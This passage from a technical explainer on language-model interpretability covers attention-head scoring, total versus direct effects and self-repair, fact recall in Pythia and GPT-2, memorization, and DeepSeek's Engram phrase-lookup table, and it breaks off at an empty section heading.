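
Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, worked out from GPT-2's weights alone what these first heads look for. A head at position i gives every earlier position j a score, and a softmax turns the scores into attention. Let e be a token's embedding, p its position vector and σ the number by which the normalization divides their sum. W and b stand for the head's learned weights. The score then splits into six terms:

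s_ij = (e_iᵀWe_j + p_iᵀWp_j + p_iᵀWe_j + e_iᵀWp_j) / (σ_i σ_j) + (b·e_j + b·p_j) / σ_j

Apart from the divisors, the first term depends only on the two tokens, so one can compute it for any pair in the vocabulary without running the model. In one head, the earlier token with the highest score at "tarian" is "Liber", the other half of "Libertarian". In another head, "Peter", "Jesse" and "Michael" score highest at "Jackson". The terms that contain only positions give higher scores to nearby tokens. Combined with the first term, they direct the head to a token that is both close and related.

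Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's token term identifies tokens that form a pair with the current one. They used AUROC, the probability that a token which forms a pair scores higher than one which doesn't, so guessing gives 0.5. By this measure, only some of the first layer's twelve heads join tokens. The best head reached 0.88 and the next two 0.81 and 0.79, while four were below 0.5.

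This table of token pairs resembles the direct path's W_U W_E, but W_U W_E scores the tokens that may follow "Michael", while the attention table scores the earlier tokens that "Jackson" attends to once it has appeared. A high score for "Michael" and "Jackson" in a first-layer head therefore doesn't show how the model predicts "Jackson". The scores alone also don't establish that the model builds a single representation of the name, because they show only where the head attends, and other weights determine what the head writes.

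### Total and direct effects

If the first layer prepares the input for all the others, removing it will damage everything they do. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) distinguishes a component's total effect, which includes this damage, from its direct effect. The total effect is the change in the output when we replace what the component writes and let every later layer react. The direct effect, introduced earlier for attention heads, excludes those reactions.

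An invented example shows how far apart they can be. The numbers are contributions to the logit difference between the right token and a rival, with the normalization held fixed:

| Component | Intact model | First layer removed | Late head removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct path | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| First layer | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |
| Late head | +2.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second late head | +0.3 | 0 | +1.3 |
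| Last MLP | −0.5 | 0 | −0.1 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.5 | +1.9 |

Removing the first layer lowers the output by 2.0, but the layer's direct effect is only 0.2. The rest of the drop occurs because later components no longer receive a usable input. Removing the late head lowers the output by only 0.6, although its direct effect is 2.0, because the components after it change what they write and partly compensate. The first layer is therefore more than three times as important as the late head when measured by ablation, even though the late head's direct effect is ten times as large.

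Deleting a layer leaves the embedding in the residual stream, so the direct path contributes +0.5 in every column. Layer deletion therefore does not measure how much the direct path contributes. It does show that the model cannot make sensible predictions without its first layer, even though the direct path is intact. Models also failed to make sensible predictions when Chang and Bergen removed their bigram subnetworks.

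A first layer can be essential without supplying any knowledge about the text. In many models, attention heads put much of their attention on the opening token, a pattern called an attention sink. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) removed the first MLP's output in Llama 3 8B at the opening position only, and no sinks formed at any depth. Later heads depended on that output, though it cannot have contained a fact about the text because the opening token is the same marker in every text.

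*A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traced attention sinks to one layer in which the opening token's vector suddenly becomes very long. Removing the sinks entirely made performance consistently worse, although moderately weakening them improved it. Some of the damage from deleting Llama's first layer may therefore occur because heads without sinks attend to the wrong places.

### When later layers make up for the loss

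The late head in the example follows a pattern that McGrath and colleagues found in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They gave the model 1,209 prompts that required a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. They ablated each attention layer and MLP in turn, replacing its output with those it produced on 15 other prompts. They measured the total effect on the logit of the model's top answer and estimated the direct effect by direct logit attribution.

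For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than its direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablation removes what the layer writes to the logits and may also disrupt later layers. But later layers can compensate. When McGrath and colleagues ablated attention layer 18, for example, attention layer 20 increased its contribution. They named this compensation the Hydra effect. Some late MLPs also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the leading answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that had raised it was ablated.

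At middle layers, the two reactions together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The compensation from later layers matched the removed layer's direct contribution most closely at layer 23 of 32, where the match explained 92% of the variance. Early layers instead had large total effects and almost no direct ones, as the extended-embedding account predicts. McGrath and colleagues did not estimate the direct path, because their breakdown of the logits includes only the layers' outputs, not the embedding.

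Rushing and Nanda extended the test to single attention heads and ordinary text in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*. They define self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the head's direct effect when the head is removed. If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the right token's logit, and removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Across Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-7B, many heads in later layers had some self-repair on the tokens where they contributed most. For heads in early layers, average self-repair was often negative, meaning that removing them also made later components contribute less to the right token's logit.

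The repair varies a lot from one token to the next. Sometimes it exceeds what was lost, so the model predicts the right token better without the head. The repair comes partly from the change in normalization scale and partly from neurons that normally cancel some of what the head writes, so it doesn't seem to require a dedicated backup system. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds with −0.7x, removing the head also removes the cancellation, and the logit falls by 0.3x. In Llama-7B, a single neuron restored at least 10% of one head's direct effect in more than 40% of the cases that Rushing and Nanda examined.

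A small drop after ablation is therefore weak evidence that a component contributes little, and this applies to the direct path too. If an experiment removed the embedding before the last few layers instead of at the final readout, those layers could compensate, and the loss would understate the path's contribution.

Cancellation is also common in intact models. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the vectors that different layers write for the same token, using about 100,000 tokens of text. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, adjacent layers tended to write partly opposite vectors, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second layer cancels about a fifth of what the first one wrote. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

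When Patrawala and colleagues then varied the strength of one layer's output, the next layer adjusted its correction roughly in proportion. This pattern emerged about a fifth of the way through OLMo 7B's training. It was absent from GPT-2 and Phi, so results on self-repair in GPT-2 may not carry over to newer models. The comparison covers only what layers write, so it doesn't show whether any layer cancels the embedding in the same way.

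### Training models with the MLPs elsewhere

Ablation tests a model whose layers have already adapted to each other. To avoid this problem, Ikeda, Yano and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch with MLPs in only some of the layers (*Layerwise Importance Analysis of Feed-Forward Networks in Transformer-based Language Models*). They enlarged these MLPs to keep the total number of weights the same, and placed them at the start, middle or end of the network. Every layer kept its attention heads.

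Models with MLPs in only 10% or 30% of their layers were nearly always worse than standard ones. With 70% or 90%, many were better. The largest models had 1.2 billion parameters and 40 layers, with MLPs in 70% of them. The table gives their improvement over a standard model, as a percentage of the standard model's score:

| Layers with MLPs | Average of nine measures | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | Test of factual questions |
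|---|---|---|---|
| First 70% | +0.69% | +0.30% | +2.04% |
| Middle 70% | +1.29% | +1.09% | +3.06% |
| Final 70% | +0.52% | −1.71% | +2.55% |

The middle placement did best in all three columns, but by small margins. On the factual questions, its advantage was larger in a 24-layer model with 570 million parameters, where it gained 3.80% while the early placement lost 0.54%. In a 40-layer model of the same size, however, placing MLPs in the first 90% of the layers gave the best average (+3.41%, against +3.36% for the middle 70%). The experiment modestly supports the view that MLPs are most useful in the middle layers, but it doesn't support the idea that answering factual questions requires MLPs in the earliest layers.

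Ikeda and colleagues also calculated an importance score for each layer, which was highest in the middle and below average at both ends. This score is less convincing than the direct comparisons. Layers at the centre of the network had no MLP only in models where at least half of the layers had none, and those models tended to do badly wherever the remaining MLPs were. The outermost layers also had no MLP in models that kept MLPs in 70% or 90% of layers, which tended to do well. The middle layers would therefore score somewhat higher even if position made no difference.

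In a 40-layer model, the middle placement leaves the first six layers without any MLP, yet the model does slightly better than a standard one. A model trained without early MLPs evidently learns to do the first MLP's usual work with attention heads, later MLPs or the direct path. Ikeda and colleagues did not examine W_U W_E, so it is unknown whether the direct path learns more bigrams when a model is trained without the first MLP.

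## How a model recalls which sport an athlete plays

We can rule out the direct path as the source of many facts a model recalls without running an experiment. A model should continue the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball". It makes this prediction at the last token, "of", where the direct path starts from the embedding of "of". The path therefore ranks "basketball", "baseball" and "football" in the same order whether the prompt names Michael Jordan or Babe Ruth. On a set with equal numbers of players from the three sports, it would be right a third of the time, the same as guessing.

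Paths that run only through MLPs at the last position have the same limit, because an MLP receives no input from other positions. Information about the athlete has to arrive through an attention head. This can be hard to see from the additive share. Suppose that after "of" the direct path raises basketball over baseball by 0.5 nats, and the full model puts the correct sport ahead by 2 nats. The direct path's share is then 25% for Jordan and −25% for Ruth, although the path carries no information about either man.

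The direct path can thus hold only associations between adjacent tokens, such as "Michael" and "Jordan" or "Babe" and "Ruth". It could supply a sport only when the sport immediately follows the name, and even then it would depend only on the name's last token.

### From a name to its attributes

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) traced the route that facts take instead of the direct path in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 XL and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J on about 1,200 prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple), and both models completed all of their prompts correctly.

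The first experiment stopped the last position from attending to the subject's tokens in a window of neighbouring layers. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other tokens, which express the relation ("is owned by"), cut it by 35% to 45%, and this effect occurred in earlier layers. The last position apparently receives information about the relation first and about the subject later.

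To see what information is available at the subject, Geva and colleagues applied the logit lens at the subject's last token and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. At layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, the top tokens for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". The **attributes rate** is the percentage of the 50 tokens that also occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, not counting common words and word fragments. They computed the same rate for the raw embeddings:

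| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean embedding of the subject's tokens | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Embedding of the subject's best token | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Residual stream at the subject's last token, upper layers | near 50% | near 50% |

The row for the best token comes close to measuring the direct path, because it lists the words that W_U W_E scores highest right after one of the subject's tokens. The path evidently links some tokens to related words. But choosing the best token inflates the figure, since a name of four tokens has four chances to produce a high rate. Using W_U could also lower the figure, because it fits raw embeddings poorly and a learned map might find more related words. Geva and colleagues acknowledge this problem for early layers but doubt that it explains the whole trend, since the rate still rises in the last few layers, where the reading is most reliable.

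A word can also be related to a subject without being a true attribute of it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Most of the increase in the attributes rate, which Geva and colleagues attribute to a process they call subject enrichment, depends on the early MLPs. They set the output of ten consecutive MLPs to zero at the subject's last token and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Removing the early MLPs lowered the rate by about 88% on average, while removing attention layers lowered it by less than 30%. Removing the first MLP also damages every later layer's input, so the 88% doesn't measure how much knowledge these MLPs store.

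The last step is extraction, in which attention heads carry the answer from the subject to the last position. There, the model's answer ranked first in the output of at least one attention layer for 68.2% of the prompts, and in that of at least one MLP layer for 31.3%. At the subject, the answer ranked only about 1,000th on average, so the heads did more than copy it. When Geva and colleagues gave the heads the subject's state from an early layer instead, extraction became up to 50% less frequent.

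Some attention heads also store part of the fact. Elhage and colleagues derived a matrix for each head, W_U W_OV W_E, that shows which tokens the head promotes when it attends to a given token. In 30.2% of the extraction events in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the answer was among the ten tokens that some head promotes most for one of the subject's tokens. A model can recall a fact stored this way with one attention head and no MLP if a single token identifies the subject.

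### Recall with five MLPs

A model has to combine the tokens of an athlete's name to recall the sport, since "Jordan" alone does not identify a basketball player. In the *Fact Finding* posts (2023), Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied this step in Pythia 2.8B. They selected 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. Each prompt began with the example "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". The team then simplified the model in stages and checked how often it still picked the correct sport out of the three.

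They numbered layers from 0, so MLP 0 is the first MLP. One attention head in layer 16 was central. It attended from the last position to the end of the athlete's name, and several other important heads relied on its output. The team replaced everything after layer 16 at the name with a linear readout, which they made without training by multiplying that head's weights by the rows of W_U for the three sports. Accuracy fell only from 100% (the result of the selection) to 98%.

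The sport was already readable much earlier, with about 90% accuracy by layer 6. The rest of the prompt made little difference, since the model looked up the sport even when given only the name. Attention layers after the first two mattered little, but removing either of the first two was catastrophic. With only the name as input and the later attention outputs replaced by their averages, accuracy was up to 94%, or 85% if the computation stopped after layer 6. Also replacing MLP 1's output with its average lowered the 85% to 81%.

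For names of two tokens, the team could write the input to the remaining MLPs as a sum. Let e_F and e_L be the embeddings of the first and last name, and m(e) the output of MLP 0 for embedding e. With the attention patterns frozen at their averages, the input to MLP 2 is

x = e_L + m(e_L) + A_0 e_F + A_1 (e_F + m(e_F)) + b

where A_0 and A_1 are fixed matrices for the heads in layers 0 and 1, and b is a constant. Since MLP 0 in Pythia receives only the current token's embedding, one could replace it with a second embedding table without changing any output. The early heads bring in the first name, and MLPs 2 to 6 turn the sum into a representation of the athlete. This reduced model has an accuracy of 86%, which is not comparable with the 81% because it covers only two-token names.

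These MLPs have to be nonlinear. Without them, any linear readout of x gives each name a score that is one number for the first name plus one for the last name, so

score(Michael Jordan) + score(Tim Duncan) = score(Michael Duncan) + score(Tim Jordan)

If both real players score above some threshold for basketball, at least one of the invented names must too. The sum still gives some information about some athletes, presumably because their names are distinctive. A linear classifier trained on the sum was right for about 50% of athletes it had not seen, compared with 33% for guessing.

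Preliminary work in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) suggests that the need for an MLP varies by athlete. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's internal state into more interpretable features, to examine an 18-layer model. One feature responded to the ends of full names and contributed to the answers for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, but not for Serena Williams. When the researchers changed an athlete's surname to Smith, the model kept its answer in exactly the cases where the feature had mattered little. The name "Serena" alone was apparently enough for the model to answer tennis. In such cases, an attention head could in principle carry the answer without any MLP first combining the tokens, though the researchers tested only a handful of names.

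The Google DeepMind team extrapolates from athletes to other facts about named entities, but did not test these in the same detail. The fifth post in the series gives the general idea some support, since the team found that early layers specialize partly in processing recent tokens.

### Why the neurons did not explain the lookup

Google DeepMind's team wanted to know how the individual neurons in MLPs 2 to 6 look up a sport, and consider that they mostly failed. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the MLP's input and passes it through a nonlinear function. The simplest way to recognize a full name is a neuron that acts as an AND gate:

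ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)

This is 1 if both tokens are present and 0 otherwise. A neuron for each athlete would be wasteful, so the team's first hypothesis was that every neuron responds to many athletes. One that responds to Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to "Tim Jordan", but such errors would differ between neurons and average out. The hypothesis failed three tests:

- **Parallel work.** If each neuron reads the name and writes the answer by itself, the five MLPs should not need each other's output. When the team cut the connections between them, performance dropped significantly, most of all for connections from MLP 2.
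- **Shared neurons.** The neurons that recognize Michael Jordan should matter equally for everything the model knows about him. The team removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts. The effects were almost uncorrelated, except for two facts whose answers are both years.
- **Direct ANDs.** The neurons that write the answer should compute the AND themselves. For the median athlete, only about 23% of the relevant effect came from ANDs that neurons had computed and written directly for the head in layer 16. Much of the rest came from earlier steps.

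Under the second hypothesis, early MLPs would "hash" each name, giving it a code unrelated to the codes of similar names, and later MLPs would look up the sport for each code. A linear classifier can't read the sport from a pure hash, so it should do no better than chance until the lookup begins. Instead, its accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The early MLPs also produced longer output vectors for known names than for unknown ones, which a pure hash would not do.

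A weaker version of this hypothesis may still be right. The team measured how far each MLP departs from the additive equation for Jordan and Duncan, on a scale where 0 means the equation holds exactly and 1 means swapped names look like unrelated ones. Most MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7, while MLPs with randomly shuffled weights scored only 0.2 to 0.4. So training made the MLPs better at separating names that share a token. But a model could separate names and look up sports in the same layers, and this weaker version is hard to disprove.

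One neuron, in MLP 5, did have a recognizable role. A random baseball player activates it more than a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time, and replacing its output with its average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But it also responds to unrelated text, such as "External" in the heading "External Links".

The small number of facts made the problem harder. Storing which of three sports an athlete plays takes about 1.6 bits, so 1,500 athletes require roughly 2,400 bits, while the five MLPs have about 50,000 neurons and 260 million weights. Many mechanisms could fit so little data, and the same neurons also have many other functions.

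### How many facts an MLP can hold

One can construct an MLP that stores a chosen set of facts instead of searching a trained model for them. *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, defines a fact set as a map from F key vectors, such as one for "France", to value vectors, such as one for "Paris". If each key could have any of F answers, one fact takes log₂ F bits and the whole set takes F log₂ F bits, or about 20 million bits for a million facts. Each weight holds a limited number of bits, so the number of weights must grow at least in proportion to F log F.

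The design reaches this limit with an encoder that turns each key into a short code of about log F numbers and a linear decoder that expands the code into an approximation of the right value. Short codes are enough because F vectors randomly projected to about log F dimensions remain distinguishable with high probability. The F log F weights come from the encoder, which has to produce about log F correct numbers for each of F keys.

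*Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (Dugan et al., 2025) drops the assumption in earlier designs that vectors are uniformly distributed, which they aren't in real models. It finds that an MLP's capacity depends on how tightly the value vectors are packed. Its measure of packing predicts the capacity of both constructed and trained MLPs (R² above 0.97). A later paper, *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026), gives formulas for setting the weights without gradient descent. Even the most compact version needs about 6 to 10 times as many weights as a trained MLP.

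The theory shows that MLPs can store facts efficiently, but not that language models use them this way. To make a one-layer transformer rely on a constructed MLP, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the residual connections, because information otherwise bypassed the MLP. They also fixed some of the attention weights so that attention could not store the facts itself. With these changes, the transformer recalled over 99% of the facts, and they could replace the facts by swapping in another MLP. An ordinary language model has residual connections, and its attention can store facts. Their design may also help explain why neurons are hard to interpret, since a single number in a compressed code need not correspond to any one fact.

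### Facts in other places

Models may not recall all facts the way they recall athletes' sports. In *Language Models Implement Simple Word2Vec-style Vector Arithmetic*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) asked models for capital cities and applied the logit lens at the last position after each layer. For one prompt, the top token in the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium was "Poland" from layer 15 to 18 and "Warsaw" from layer 19. The MLP in layer 19 made the change by adding a vector. Here the country reached the last position before the model looked up its capital, whereas Pythia looked up the sport at the athlete's name and then moved it.

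The added vector also worked for countries other than Poland. Merullo and colleagues inserted it while the model processed a repeating list of unrelated words that led it to predict a country's name next. This raised the rank of that country's capital from about 10th to 3rd on average, and the capital came first in 21.3% of cases. The vector seems to express the relation "capital of", while the link between a particular country and its capital must come partly from how the model arranges their vectors. That arrangement may include W_E and W_U, but the model still needs attention to bring in the country and an MLP to apply the relation.

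The roles of attention and MLPs in recall also differ between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) found that early MLPs were central to recall in GPT-type models, while in Qwen models the facts were more concentrated in attention.

*Darkness Visible* disputes the claim that the last MLP of GPT-2 Small stores facts. Earlier research had identified "knowledge neurons", which appeared to store individual facts. *Darkness Visible* applied the same method to 20 prompts and found mostly the same neurons each time, whatever the fact. Setting the 20 highest-ranked neurons for each prompt to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, whereas removing a stored fact should lower it. The paper concludes that this MLP adjusts predictions that attention has already assembled. It notes that this is compatible with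 the results of Geva and colleagues, because earlier MLPs may still supply the attributes.

### Phrases, facts and long passages

"Memorized" can refer to a fixed phrase, a fact about a named subject or a long passage that the model recites word for word. The architecture sets a minimum route for each of them:

| What the model has memorized | Example | Shortest possible route |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase of two tokens | "Barack" → "Obama" | Direct path |
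| Longer phrase | "the United States of" → "America" | One attention head |
| Fact, if one token identifies the subject | "Serena" → "tennis" | One attention head |
| Fact, if the subject needs several tokens | "Michael Jordan" → "basketball" | Attention and usually an MLP |
| Long passage | 32 tokens recited exactly | Differs from token to token |

A trained model may take a much longer route than the minimum, as experiments by Haviv and colleagues showed for idioms. In a long passage, a model can easily predict many tokens without having memorized the text. The direct path could supply some of these, but the model must also produce the unpredictable tokens to recite the passage exactly.

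In *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) studied passages that Pythia models reproduce exactly for 32 tokens after a 32-token prompt. They estimated how much each group of weights would contribute to learning a passage if the model trained on it again. The contributions were spread across the model but were strongest in the lower layers and, by type of component, in the MLPs. The input embeddings also changed the most during training, which could suggest that they store part of the text.

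An ablation gave evidence against this. When Eichin and colleagues set the embedding weights with the highest scores to zero, both recitation and predictions on ordinary text broke down. By contrast, removing at most 0.02% of Pythia 1B's weights, all in the layers, nearly eliminated recitation, and smaller removals changed the loss on other text by less than 0.1. The embedding test does not isolate the direct path, since every layer also depends on the embeddings. But it gives no evidence that W_E stores the passages separately from what the model needs for all text.

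Most of the weights Eichin and colleagues removed from the layers were in attention, although the learning scores had pointed to the MLPs. In models of up to 1 billion parameters, intervening on a single head was enough to stop the recitation. The test used 64 memorized passages, and they say the effects on other predictions remain unclear. A single early head could also be necessary without storing any of the text, because many later components depend on its output.

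Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, found that recitation depended on many heads in larger models. They searched for heads that GPT-2 XL could lose without getting worse at predicting Wikipedia text, and removed 729 of its 1,200. The number of passages it recited fell 91.5%, from 5,540 to 473, while its perplexity on Wikipedia improved from 10.08 to 9.16. Removing 729 random heads reduced recitation slightly more but raised perplexity to 146.82. A search based on a different benchmark selected other heads, and removing those also reduced recitation substantially.

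The removed heads did not necessarily store 91.5% of the memorized text, because a single wrong token ends an exact recitation. If errors were independent, an error rate of about 7% per token would leave only a tenth of 32-token passages intact (0.93³² ≈ 0.10). The top token's lead over the runner-up did fall by about half on memorized text, from 7.68 to 3.86 logits, and hardly changed on other text. However, Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro describe their evidence on the mechanism as correlational and did not examine what the MLPs contribute.

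Starting a recitation also seems to require more of the model than continuing one. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for the smallest parts of a model that could do either. The parts that could start a recitation could also continue it, but the parts found for continuing one could not start it, possibly because once a few words of the passage are in place, the next token often follows from the most recent ones and a shorter route is enough. *Guess or Recall?* argues that the text of a memorized paragraph, unlike a single fact, is not encoded at any one point in the model.

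## DeepSeek's Engram, a model with a lookup table for short phrases

To recognize the name "Michael Jordan", Pythia uses attention heads to combine the two words and several MLPs to turn them into a representation of the athlete. A model could instead look up a vector for the whole name in a table. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed such a table, called Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the design and reports what a model loses when the table is switched off. Because the table is a separate set of weights, removing it seems to be a cleaner test of where a model stores facts than removing a layer, though the layers were trained with the table and may depend on it for more than facts.

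### N-Grammer, an earlier table for pairs

*N-Grammer* (Roy, Anil and colleagues, 2022) had already added a table of token pairs to a transformer. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about a billion pairs, too many for each to have its own row. N-Grammer therefore groups similar tokens into a few thousand clusters and combines the cluster numbers of the current and previous tokens. A hash function, a fixed formula, then maps each combination to one of a smaller number of rows, so unrelated pairs sometimes share a row. The model appends the row's vector to the token's embedding before the first layer.

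The best version had 16 layers and reached a perplexity of 14.79 on web text, compared with 15.32 for an ordinary 16-layer transformer and 14.70 for a 20-layer one. It ran about 8% faster than the 20-layer model but had more parameters than either ordinary transformer. Roy and colleagues tried twelve versions, and five did worse than the ordinary 16-layer model, so the method needed tuning.

Moving the lookup later in the best version raised perplexity to 14.92 when it came after the first layer, 15.13 in the middle of the network and 15.17 at the end. A vector retrieved at the end can only go almost straight to the unembedding, and placing the lookup there kept less than a third of the improvement over the ordinary model. The table apparently helps mostly by giving later layers a better input, though these are small differences between single models.

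### From the last few tokens to the residual stream

Engram works in five steps at each position:

1. It gives tokens that differ only in details such as capitals or a leading space the same number. This shrinks a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens by 23%.
2. It takes the last two tokens as one key and the last three as another. At the end of "Princess of Wales", the keys are "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales".
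3. For each key, eight hash functions pick one row each from eight tables. Two phrases may share a row in one table but are unlikely to do so in all eight. The sixteen rows together form a vector e of 1,280 numbers.
4. It compares e with the residual stream h and computes a gate α between 0 and 1.
5. It multiplies the retrieved content by α, mixes in a little from earlier positions, and adds the result to the residual stream just before the layer's attention heads.

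The gate and the gated content are

α = σ(Norm(h) · Norm(W_K e) / √d), v = α W_V e

where W_K and W_V are learned matrices, d is the width of the residual stream and σ is the sigmoid function. Leaving aside learned gains, each normalized vector has length √d, so the expression in brackets is √d times the cosine of the angle between them. With d = 2,560, a cosine of 0.05 opens the gate to 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 closes it to 0.07. The model can thus ignore a row that does not fit the context, for instance because another phrase shares it. (The models in the paper have four parallel residual streams, each with its own gate.)

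Cheng and colleagues put Engram at layers 2 and 15 of a 30-layer model. In a smaller model with a single lookup, layer 2 worked best. Layer 1 was worse, probably because no attention head has yet brought in the context the gate needs. N-Grammer has no gate, which may be why it worked best at the input.

Engram's lookup is a shallow path, separate from the direct path, which remains because Engram leaves W_E and W_U as they were. The lookup depends on several tokens and on the gate, and most of the layers come after it. Some of what it writes at layer 2 may reach the unembedding unchanged, but Cheng and colleagues do not measure how much. When *Tokenizer-Agnostic Engram Module* (2026) restricted the keys to single tokens, the same information that W_E receives, the table contributed little.

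A lookup also replaces only part of fact recall. Cheng and colleagues motivate Engram with an earlier finding that a model took about six layers to go from representing Wales the country to representing Diana, Princess of Wales. But the key "Princess of Wales" applies to every holder of the title, so later layers would still have to bring in "Diana". A row for "Michael Jordan" adds its vector at the token "Jordan", and an attention head must still move the sport to the end of the prompt.

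### Against a model of the same size

The baseline, MoE-27B, is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many alternative MLPs, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. To make Engram-27B, Cheng and colleagues cut the selectable experts per layer from 72 to 55 and used the freed parameters for lookup tables, which hold 5.7 billion parameters. Both models have 26.7 billion parameters, use 3.8 billion per token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order.

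| Test | Content | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Facts, many about obscure entities | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA | General trivia | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MMLU | Exam questions in many subjects | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
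| CCPM | Matching classical Chinese poetry | 79.6 | 87.1 | +7.5 |

PopQA and TriviaQA improved least of the tests in this results table, but they should have improved most if the lookup table mainly gave the model more facts. Cheng and colleagues argue that with the lookup, early layers no longer need to assemble familiar phrases, which leaves more depth for reasoning. The scores are consistent with this explanation, but they don't test it. Enlarging the lookup tables to 18.5 billion parameters raised PopQA to 21.2 and TriviaQA to 51.8, which are still modest gains.

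The amount a table can replace is also limited. In tests on smaller models, Cheng and colleagues kept the total size fixed and varied the table's share of the parameters that a given token does not use. A share of 20% to 25% worked best. At about 60%, the model was no better than one without a table.

### Earlier predictions in the logit lens

To test whether Engram effectively adds depth, Cheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to each layer and measured the KL divergence from the model's final prediction. The divergence was lower in the Engram models than in MoE-27B, especially in the early layers. They conclude that predictions form in earlier layers with Engram.

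The lens cannot show why the KL divergence is lower. A table trained on next-token prediction can learn which tokens usually follow "Princess of" and write that information in a form that W_U decodes well. The KL divergence would then fall even if the later layers did the same work as before. The baseline's early layers may also contain as much information, but in a form that the lens misses.

A second comparison, using centered kernel alignment, avoids the problem with W_U. It measures whether inputs with similar representations in one layer also have similar representations in another, regardless of the directions each layer uses to encode them. By this measure, layer 5 of Engram-27B most resembled about layer 12 of MoE-27B. However, Cheng and colleagues used the states at the last token of named entities, where a phrase table should help most, so the seven-layer gain may not hold for ordinary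 text.

### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues then suppressed Engram's output in the trained model and left everything else unchanged. On factual tests, the model kept only 29% (TriviaQA) to 44% of its original score. On reading comprehension, where the answer is in a passage the model has just read, it kept 81% to 93%. Part of this difference comes from the test format, because a model that guessed on the four-choice RACE-High test would still keep about 32% of Engram-27B's score. But 81% is far above that, so guessing doesn't explain the whole difference.

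Cheng and colleagues call the table the model's "primary repository for parametric knowledge", meaning knowledge in the weights. They also warn that removing the table could add noise because the model never trained without it, so they focus on these two kinds of test. This problem affects the factual tests too. Keeping 29% of its TriviaQA score would leave Engram-27B with about 15 points, while the dense model in the same study, with 4.1 billion parameters and no table, scored 33.0. Engram-27B has about 21 billion parameters outside its tables, so either its layers learned very few facts during training or they cannot retrieve the facts they learned without their usual input.

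We can't tell which it is from the good reading scores. A model that represents a rare name poorly can still copy an answer from a passage, but it would have trouble recalling a fact involving that name, regardless of where it stores the fact.

Kocur (2026), in *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, compared such models with ones that never had a table. The experiment used Chorus, a related design whose tables feed the input and the attention heads of many layers, and small models trained on Polish texts printed before 1918. The figures are the percentage of 688 factual questions answered correctly:

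| Model size without tables | Trained without tables | Trained with tables | Same model, n-gram tables set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 million | 7.6% | 8.9% | 5.4% |
| 47 million | 12.3% | 14.6% | 6.0% |
| 107 million | 16.1% | 21.1% | 4.5% |
| 204 million | 23.0% | 21.8% | 5.4% |
| 349 million | 23.3% | 24.0% | 6.7% |

At 204 million parameters, setting the tables to zero removes three quarters of the correct answers, yet a model trained without tables answers at least as many questions correctly as the intact model. The drop therefore does not measure how much knowledge the tables added. Training may have moved facts from the layers into the tables, or the layers may have come to rely on the tables to retrieve facts stored in the layers, or both. As Kocur notes, zeroing the tables changes the input of every layer.

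### Evidence from released models

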